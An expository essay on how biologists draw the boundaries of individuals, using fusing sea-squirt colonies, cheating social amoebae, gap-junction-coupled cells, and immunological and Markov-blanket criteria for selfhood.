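Biologists can watch organisms fuse, reject each other or take each other over. They can measure whether two bodies share blood, which cells survive and whose offspring appear, but they have to interpret those measurements to decide whether the result is one agent or two.

### Sea squirts that fuse or reject each other

The sea squirt *Botryllus schlosseri* lives in colonies on underwater surfaces. A colony begins as a single swimming larva, which settles and buds off genetically identical bodies about 2 mm long. Each body has its own heart and gut, but they share a network of blood vessels. A piece cut from the colony will keep growing on its own. *First chromosome-level genome assembly of the colonial chordate model Botryllus schlosseri (Tunicata)* opens with a passage by John Steinbeck, who thought that each member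 was one animal and the colony was another.

When two colonies of *Botryllus schlosseri* grow into each other, the tips of their outermost blood vessels touch first. Either the tips fuse and the colonies share blood, or an inflammatory reaction leaves a dark scar that blocks fusion. The result depends on one region of DNA, called *fuhc*. Each colony has two copies, which may be different versions. Two colonies fuse if they share at least one version and reject each other if they share none (De Tomaso and Rodriguez-Valbuena, 2025, *Histocompatibility in Botryllus schlosseri and the origins of adaptive immunity*).

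Most populations have more than 300 versions. If there were 300 and all were equally common, two unrelated colonies would have about a 1.3% chance of being compatible. Two offspring of the same parents would have a 75% chance, provided the parents had four different versions between them. Colonies therefore fuse mostly with close relatives. (Contact can have other results too. *From seabed to sickbed* lists one-sided rejection, retreat and indifference.)

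Colonies fuse or reject each other whether or not anyone observes them, so this boundary doesn't seem to depend on an observer. But compatibility doesn't sort colonies into individuals. De Tomaso and Rodriguez-Valbuena point out that a colony with versions *a* and *b* can fuse with an *a/d* colony on one side and a *b/e* colony on the other. Those two have no version in common, so they would reject each other if they touched. So being able to fuse can't be the same as being one individual, because two things identical to a third must be identical to each other. Counting everything with connected blood vessels as one individual avoids this problem, but that individual may then include two colonies that would have rejected each other.

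Rejection also seems to happen only at the edge of a colony. Rinkevich, Weissman and De Tomaso (1998), in *Transplantation of Fu/HC-Incompatible Zooids in Botryllus schlosseri Results in Chimerism*, studied six pairs of colonies that rejected each other on contact. They moved whole bodies from one colony into the middle of its partner, bypassing the vessel tips. None of the 114 transplants, including controls within the same colony, produced a scar. The transplanted bodies disappeared within days, but so did the controls.

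Three to four weeks later, Rinkevich and colleagues found the donor's DNA in seven of the eight recipient colonies they sampled, including in places far from the transplant. Elsewhere the paper gives the figure as 11 of 12. The donor's cells had probably multiplied inside colonies that would have rejected the donor at their edges. The researchers caution that they could observe only the response, and a colony might recognize foreign cells without visibly reacting. Even so, whether a colony rejects foreign cells seems to depend on how the cells get in as well as on their genes.

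### What happens to the partners after fusion

A colony replaces all its bodies every week. During a 48-hour period each week, the stem cells that make eggs and sperm travel through the blood to the new bodies. If two colonies have fused, one colony's stem cells can settle in the other's bodies.

In *Increased collective migration correlates with germline stem cell competition*, Fentress and De Tomaso (2023) fused compatible colonies, waited at least six weekly generations and tested the genes of ten testes. In 15% of the pairs, every testis came from the same partner, and that partner won again when the researchers repeated the pairing. Winning stem cells moved faster in the laboratory than losing ones.

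A takeover can last for years, even after the colonies are surgically separated. *Stem Cells and Innate Immunity in Aquatic Invertebrates* describes an older experiment in which colonies were fused for only a few days, but some went on producing the other partner's offspring for 15 weekly generations. By then the colonies no longer shared circulation and would have looked separate to an observer, but one had the body tissues of one partner and the eggs or sperm of the other.

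The bodies can also compete. Sometimes one partner's bodies stop developing and the other partner absorbs them, even if the absorbed partner was three times larger. According to *Invertebrate Immunity, Natural Transplantation Immunity, Somatic and Germ Cell Parasitism*, the absorbed partner's germ cells often survive and take over some or all of the other's reproductive organs.

After a complete takeover of this kind, one partner has living bodies but will have no more offspring, while the other has offspring but no bodies, so it is hard to say which has survived. *How many ways can you die?* argues that several concepts of an organism imply several kinds of biological death. By that reasoning, each partner has died in one sense and survived in another.

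Like Critch's two paramecia, the colonies open their boundaries by their own rules, but one of them can lose its ability to reproduce as a result. De Tomaso and Rodriguez-Valbuena think this danger explains why *fuhc* has so many versions. If they are right, this boundary exists partly because of the pressure that colonies put on one another.

### Amoebae that join into one body

The social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* lives in soil as separate cells that eat bacteria. When food runs out, the cells gather into a single body, which *Kin Discrimination Increases with Genetic Distance in a Social Amoeba* puts at roughly 10,000 to 100,000 cells. The body crawls to a new place and grows a thin stalk with a ball of spores on top. About 20% of the cells die to form the stalk, which makes it easier for passing insects to pick up the spores.

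If all the cells belong to one strain, the spores carry the same genes as the cells that died. In a mixture of strains, one can gain by leaving the others to form the stalk, which biologists call cheating.

Two proteins on the cell surface, TgrB1 and TgrC1, help cells avoid such mixtures. TgrC1 on one cell acts as a signal to its receptor, TgrB1, on another. Holland, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) explain in *Hypermutable hotspot enables the rapid evolution of self/non-self recognition genes in Dictyostelium* that cells with matching types cooperate, while mismatched cells form separate bodies. But the separation can be temporary. Ho and Shaulsky (2015) found in *Temporal regulation of kin recognition maintains recognition-cue diversity and suppresses cheating* that cells of a rare type were excluded at first but later rejoined the majority and made spores. An observer would therefore count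 two groups early on and one later.

The recognition system also affects who can exploit whom. In *The greenbeard gene tgrB1 regulates altruism and cheating in Dictyostelium discoideum*, Katoh-Kurasawa, Lehmann and Shaulsky (2024) deleted the gene for TgrB1 and mixed the mutants with an equal number of normal cells. The mutants made 1.4 million spores in the mixture, while the same number of mutants alone made fewer than 200,000. Their normal partners made 24% fewer spores than they would have alone. The mutants couldn't cheat when their TgrC1 didn't match their partners' type, so they had to be accepted as partners to exploit the other cells.

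Walker, Sherpa and colleagues (2023), in *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG*, describe an experiment by an earlier team, which started 24 lines from one strain and passed each through 31 rounds of growth, or about 290 generations. In every round, the team thoroughly mixed a million spores so that any new mutant would mostly have non-mutants as neighbours. By the end, 19 lines cheated their ancestor. On average, 31% of the cells tested from each line could no longer form a fruiting body (the stalk with its spores) on their own, and in one line, 69% could not.

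These mutants might have just been better at feeding, so Walker and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which they kept the cells from forming fruiting bodies. Mutants that couldn't form fruiting bodies hardly increased, so their advantage probably came from cheating.

Cheaters that depend completely on others seem to be absent in the wild. One reason is that wild cells mostly join close relatives, so such a cheater would often have nobody to exploit. A second reason may be that cheaters shorten the stalk. In *shortened stalks may limit obligate cheater success*, Medina, Larsen and colleagues (2024) mixed a wild strain with a cheater descended from it. The stalk was about 1.6 mm high without cheaters, and each additional 10% of cheaters shortened it by 0.134 mm. Flies carry fewer spores from flattened fruiting bodies, so a shorter stalk probably means fewer spores spread.

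Medina and colleagues also used stalk height to infer how cheaters gain their advantage. If cheaters forced their partners to form the stalk, it should stay at full height until about 80% of the cells were cheaters, because the other 20% would be enough to build it. The stalk got shorter well before that, which suggests cheaters mostly avoid the work themselves without making their partners do more. An observer who counted only spores would see cheaters gaining in either case and couldn't tell how much pressure they put on their partners.

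### Cells joined by gap junctions

Most animals avoid this kind of conflict by growing from a single cell, so nearly all their cells have the same genes. But shared genes don't explain how the cells coordinate. Many neighbouring cells are connected by gap junctions, channels that let ions and small molecules pass directly between them. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* compares this connection to a partial fusion and uses it to explain how the border of a self can expand or contract.

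In *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (2019), the biologist Michael Levin draws that border around the events a system can measure, model and try to affect. He uses "goal" as engineers do, for a state that a system works to reach and returns to after a disturbance. A single cell regulates conditions in and near itself. Connected cells can regulate much larger features that no single cell could measure, such as the length of a limb. In *Bioelectric networks* (2023), Levin calls the electrical signals between cells a "cognitive glue" that joins them into a larger self.

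Some of his evidence comes from groups of cells that make the same choice. In an early embryo, cells on the left and right activate different genes. When experimenters disrupted the signals that normally control this difference, each side became left or right at random, but all the cells on a side made the same choice. If 20 cells had chosen independently, the chance of them all matching would have been about 1 in 500,000.

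Similar behavior alone doesn't show that the cells are one unit, since solar panels under the same sun also behave alike. Experiments that change the connections between cells are better evidence. If someone cuts an early embryo in half, each half can grow into a whole, normal animal instead of part of one. But a cut breaks every kind of connection, so it doesn't show which kind mattered.

Biologists have cut pieces from flatworms and briefly treated them with a drug that blocks gap junctions, which connect neighboring cells. Some pieces grew a head at each end instead of a head and a tail. When the researchers later cut these worms again in plain water, two-headed worms grew back. Connections between cells therefore affect what the cells build, and briefly blocking them can have a lasting effect. But a two-headed worm still has one continuous body, and the experiment doesn't determine whether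 it has one self or two.

Levin interprets cancer as a shrinking of the self. When communication fails, cells stop working towards the body's goals and pursue only their own. One of his examples fits this awkwardly, because the cells in it stop behaving as part of the body but still act as a group. Certain treatments make the pigment cells of some frogs cancer-like. The outcome varies from animal to animal, but within any one animal either all the pigment cells convert or none do.

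Gap junctions also show how two ideas of a boundary can conflict. For Levin, they help make two cells parts of one self. By Critch's measure they are leaks, because influence passes between the cells' interiors without going through their surface receptors. Both descriptions could be correct, since strong leakage between two cells is a reason to look for one boundary around the pair.

Levin expects more than one definition of an agent to be useful, and he doesn't claim to have found the only correct boundary. He judges definitions by how well they help people predict and control living things. That criterion is his choice, but once he has made it, experiments can show whether changing the connections between cells changes what the cells regulate.

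### Cooperation and conflict

*Some theoretical insights into the hologenome theory of evolution* summarizes a proposal by the biologists David Queller and Joan Strassmann, who also worked on several of the amoeba experiments. They propose that a system is more of an organism the more its parts cooperate and the less they conflict. It doesn't matter how the parts are inherited, so they need not be related. Both measures are necessary, because the stones in a heap don't conflict but don't cooperate either.

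A fruiting body that grows from one strain of amoeba scores well on both. A mixture with cheaters can have nearly the same shape but scores worse, because one strain gains by exploiting the other. Similarly, while their stem cells compete, two fused *Botryllus* colonies are less of an organism than either colony was before they fused.

An observer has to pick out a group before this method can grade it. The observer also has to choose which parts to compare, which in a mixed fruiting body could be individual cells or whole strains, and decide how much conflict to allow. Allowing none would exclude nearly everything. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* (Bourke, 2023) argues that conflict remains important even after separate organisms have evolved into a larger individual. An ant colony, for example, can have conflict over who replaces its queen.

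*Contextual organismality* objects that such scores treat a group as if it didn't change. In *Botryllus*, for example, once one partner's stem cells have taken over the germline throughout a fused colony, an observer may measure no conflict. The colony then looks more like an organism than it did during the contest, although one partner no longer reproduces. Measures of information had the same problem with the two bits that came to agree.

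### What the immune system tolerates

In *Immunology and individuality*, the philosopher Thomas Pradeu (2019) notes that "self" and "nonself" have been central terms in immunology since the 1940s, and that immunologists took the idea of a self from philosophy. According to *Do concepts of individuality account for individuation practices*, his own criterion is that anything an organism's immune system rejects is not part of that organism.

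Whether something is part of an organism doesn't depend on where it came from. Gut bacteria can belong to an organism if its immune system tolerates them, even though they weren't in the fertilized egg. A cell that did come from the egg can stop being a part if disease makes the immune system reject it. The boundary can therefore move during an organism's life, as *How many ways can you die?* emphasizes.

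Pradeu's criterion leaves less to the observer than Queller and Strassmann's does. Once someone adopts it, the organism's own cells determine what is inside, and biologists can find this out by experiment. But the observer still has to choose immune tolerance over, say, shared reproduction. In pregnancy, the mother's tolerance of the foetus would favour treating it as part of her, while the conflict between them would count against treating the pair as one organism.

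The transplants in *Botryllus* are harder for this criterion. Cells from an incompatible colony provoke rejection at the edge but seem to live undisturbed inside, so by this criterion they apparently become part of the colony just by getting past its edge. The criterion would also count a tumour or a parasite as part of the body if it hid from the immune system. That seems right for the tumour, which grew from the body's own cells, but less so for the parasite.

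### Whether the criteria pick the same unit

These criteria give different counts when applied to the cases. Amoebae don't have an immune system like ours, so the tolerance column uses their recognition proteins instead.

| Case | Connected body | Genes | Cooperation and conflict | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea squirt colonies that reject each other | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Fused colonies whose stem cells compete | 1 | 2 | Between 1 and 2 | 1 |
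| Fused colonies after a complete germline takeover | 1 | 2 | Closer to 1, if judged only at that moment | 1 |
| Fruiting body from one strain of amoeba | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fruiting body from a wild strain and a matching cheater | 1 | 2 | Between 1 and 2 | 1 |

All four criteria agree on colonies that reject each other and on a fruiting body formed by a single strain. They disagree in the other cases, where genetically different partners are closely coupled. Most familiar animals grow from one cell and don't fuse with their neighbours, so the criteria usually agree on them.

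*Do heritable immune responses extend physiological individuality?* notes that conceptions of individuality sometimes give contradictory answers about what counts as an individual. On Dupré's view, the criteria would identify different individuals, all of them real. Shared circulation and shared descent are both real relations, and a fused colony can have the first without the second. His view removes the contradiction, but anyone who wants a single count still has to say which kind of individual they are counting.

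### Boundaries that are constantly rebuilt

All these criteria can be applied at a single moment, but a living boundary lasts only because the organism keeps rebuilding it. One commentator on the article by Bruineberg and colleagues argues that Markov blankets miss this, also using *Dictyostelium* as an example. A crawling amoeba continually takes in pieces of its outer membrane and adds new ones, and it can replace the whole membrane in 4 to 10 minutes. A blanket made of particular molecules would therefore break up long before the cell died.

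Friston denied that candle flames have blankets, but the commentator replies that cells are much more like flames than like pendulums. When two pendulums hanging from the same beam stop swinging, the beam remains, whereas a cell that stops its chemistry loses the means of repairing its membrane. Jonas similarly wrote in 1953 that a feedback machine exists whether or not it is running, but an organism has to keep going to exist.

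A defender of blankets can define them by roles instead of particular molecules, as Beck and Ramstead do with labels that move. The membrane is then whatever forms the cell's edge at the time. This accounts for the replacement of molecules, but the commentator also objects that someone must first identify the organization that lasts while its material changes, and that it is then unclear what the blanket adds. The commentator's other objection is that a blanket describes how a structure limits the activity around it, but not how that activity maintains the structure.

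The second objection is stronger. Two systems could have the same statistical boundary over some period even if only one of them was rebuilding it. An experimenter could tell them apart by cutting off their energy and seeing which boundary decays. This test is close to Barandiaran and colleagues' condition that an agent must produce its own boundary. But the flame would also pass the test, so renewal is not enough to make something alive or an agent.

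Renewal also gives other organisms' cells a way into a colony. A *Botryllus* colony survives by replacing all its bodies every week, and each time its stem cells have to travel to the new ones. If the colony has fused with another, the partner's stem cells also travel to the new bodies, and some arrive before the colony's own.
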